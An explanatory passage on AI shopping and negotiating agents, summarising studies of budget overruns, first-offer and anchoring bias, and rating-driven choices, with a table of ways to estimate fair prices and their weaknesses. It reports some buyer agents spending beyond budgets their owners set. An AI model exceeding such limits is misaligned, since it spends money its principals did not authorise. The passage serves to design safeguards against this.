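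Some buyers also exceeded their budgets, at rates from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. This never happened when the budget was at or above the retail price.

Buyer agents with the lowest budgets got discounts nearly nine percentage points larger than those with the highest. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents bargain less hard when they have more money. The budget limit itself probably explains part of the gap, since a buyer with $700 can't afford a $1,000 product without a 30% discount. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones did better, so current models may overpay less often.

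Agents also tend to accept the first offer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. All the models were severely biased toward the first proposal, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did.

When the agents' search results grew from three sellers to 100, customers' total benefit (the value they received minus the price they paid) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the sellers. Some of these losses came from unsuitable purchases rather than overpaying. Still, if an owner wants several quotes, separate code should collect them until a deadline and only then let the agent choose.

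The seller's opening price also affects what an agent pays. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested opening prices of $550 and $520 for a camera and found that agents anchored on them. The average deal was cheaper when the buyer made the first offer. The software should therefore set the maximum price before the agent reads the seller's price.

The order and presentation of a list can also sway an agent. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, first checks whether the order of the options affects a model's choices so much that they reveal no preference. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much extra an agent will pay because of a seller's marketing. If a badge makes a $115 product as attractive as a $100 one, the badge is worth $15 to the seller. The paper also found a strong bias toward the first option listed.

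Customer ratings are a poor substitute for a price check. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. OpenAI's o4 Mini showed a bias of 81.2 percentage points toward the higher-rated product, although ratings are often only weakly related to measured quality. Llama 4 Maverick showed a bias of 93.2 points toward the cheaper product, which a seller could exploit by advertising a low price and adding fees later.

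### Substitutes for a market price

| Substitute | Where it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Several quotes | Common goods and services | One seller may run several shops, or sellers may copy each other's prices |
| Past prices | Repeat purchases and used goods | Records go out of date, and a seller can trade with itself to create them |
| Cost floor | Things the agent sells | A false invoice raises the floor, and old stock may be worth less than it cost |
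| Small test trade | New suppliers, tokens and vaults | A dishonest seller can honour small orders and cheat on a large one |
| Delay | Sudden price moves and high-pressure offers | A patient attacker can wait, and an honest offer may expire |
| Human appraisal | Large or unusual purchases | The person may lack expertise or see only what the seller provides |

Combining substitutes for a market price helps if the same trick wouldn't distort all of them. Suppose an agent finds a used server for $4,000, and two other shops ask $4,500. The same seller may own all three shops, and the higher prices may only make the offer look like a bargain. If the purchase records of the agent's owner show that similar servers cost about $2,600 last month, the software has a good reason to refuse, since the seller can't change those records.

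Small test trades are most useful for checking whether a sale or withdrawal works at all. Buying $20 of a token and selling it again can expose a contract that doesn't let buyers sell. But the test doesn't show how much $20,000 of the token would sell for, and the contract's owner may still be able to block sales later. A $20 test withdrawal from a vault has the same limits.

Delaying a trade works best when the attacker has to keep spending money to maintain a false price. A fraudulent shop can leave an offer open for another day at almost no cost. A human appraisal could catch that fraud, but a $50 expert opinion isn't worth buying for a $40 lamp.

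When the software has no usable estimate of an item's value, it can record the value as zero and count the full price against the agent's loss budget. An agent with a monthly budget of $100 could then buy a $40 lamp without a person's approval, but not a $4,000 painting.
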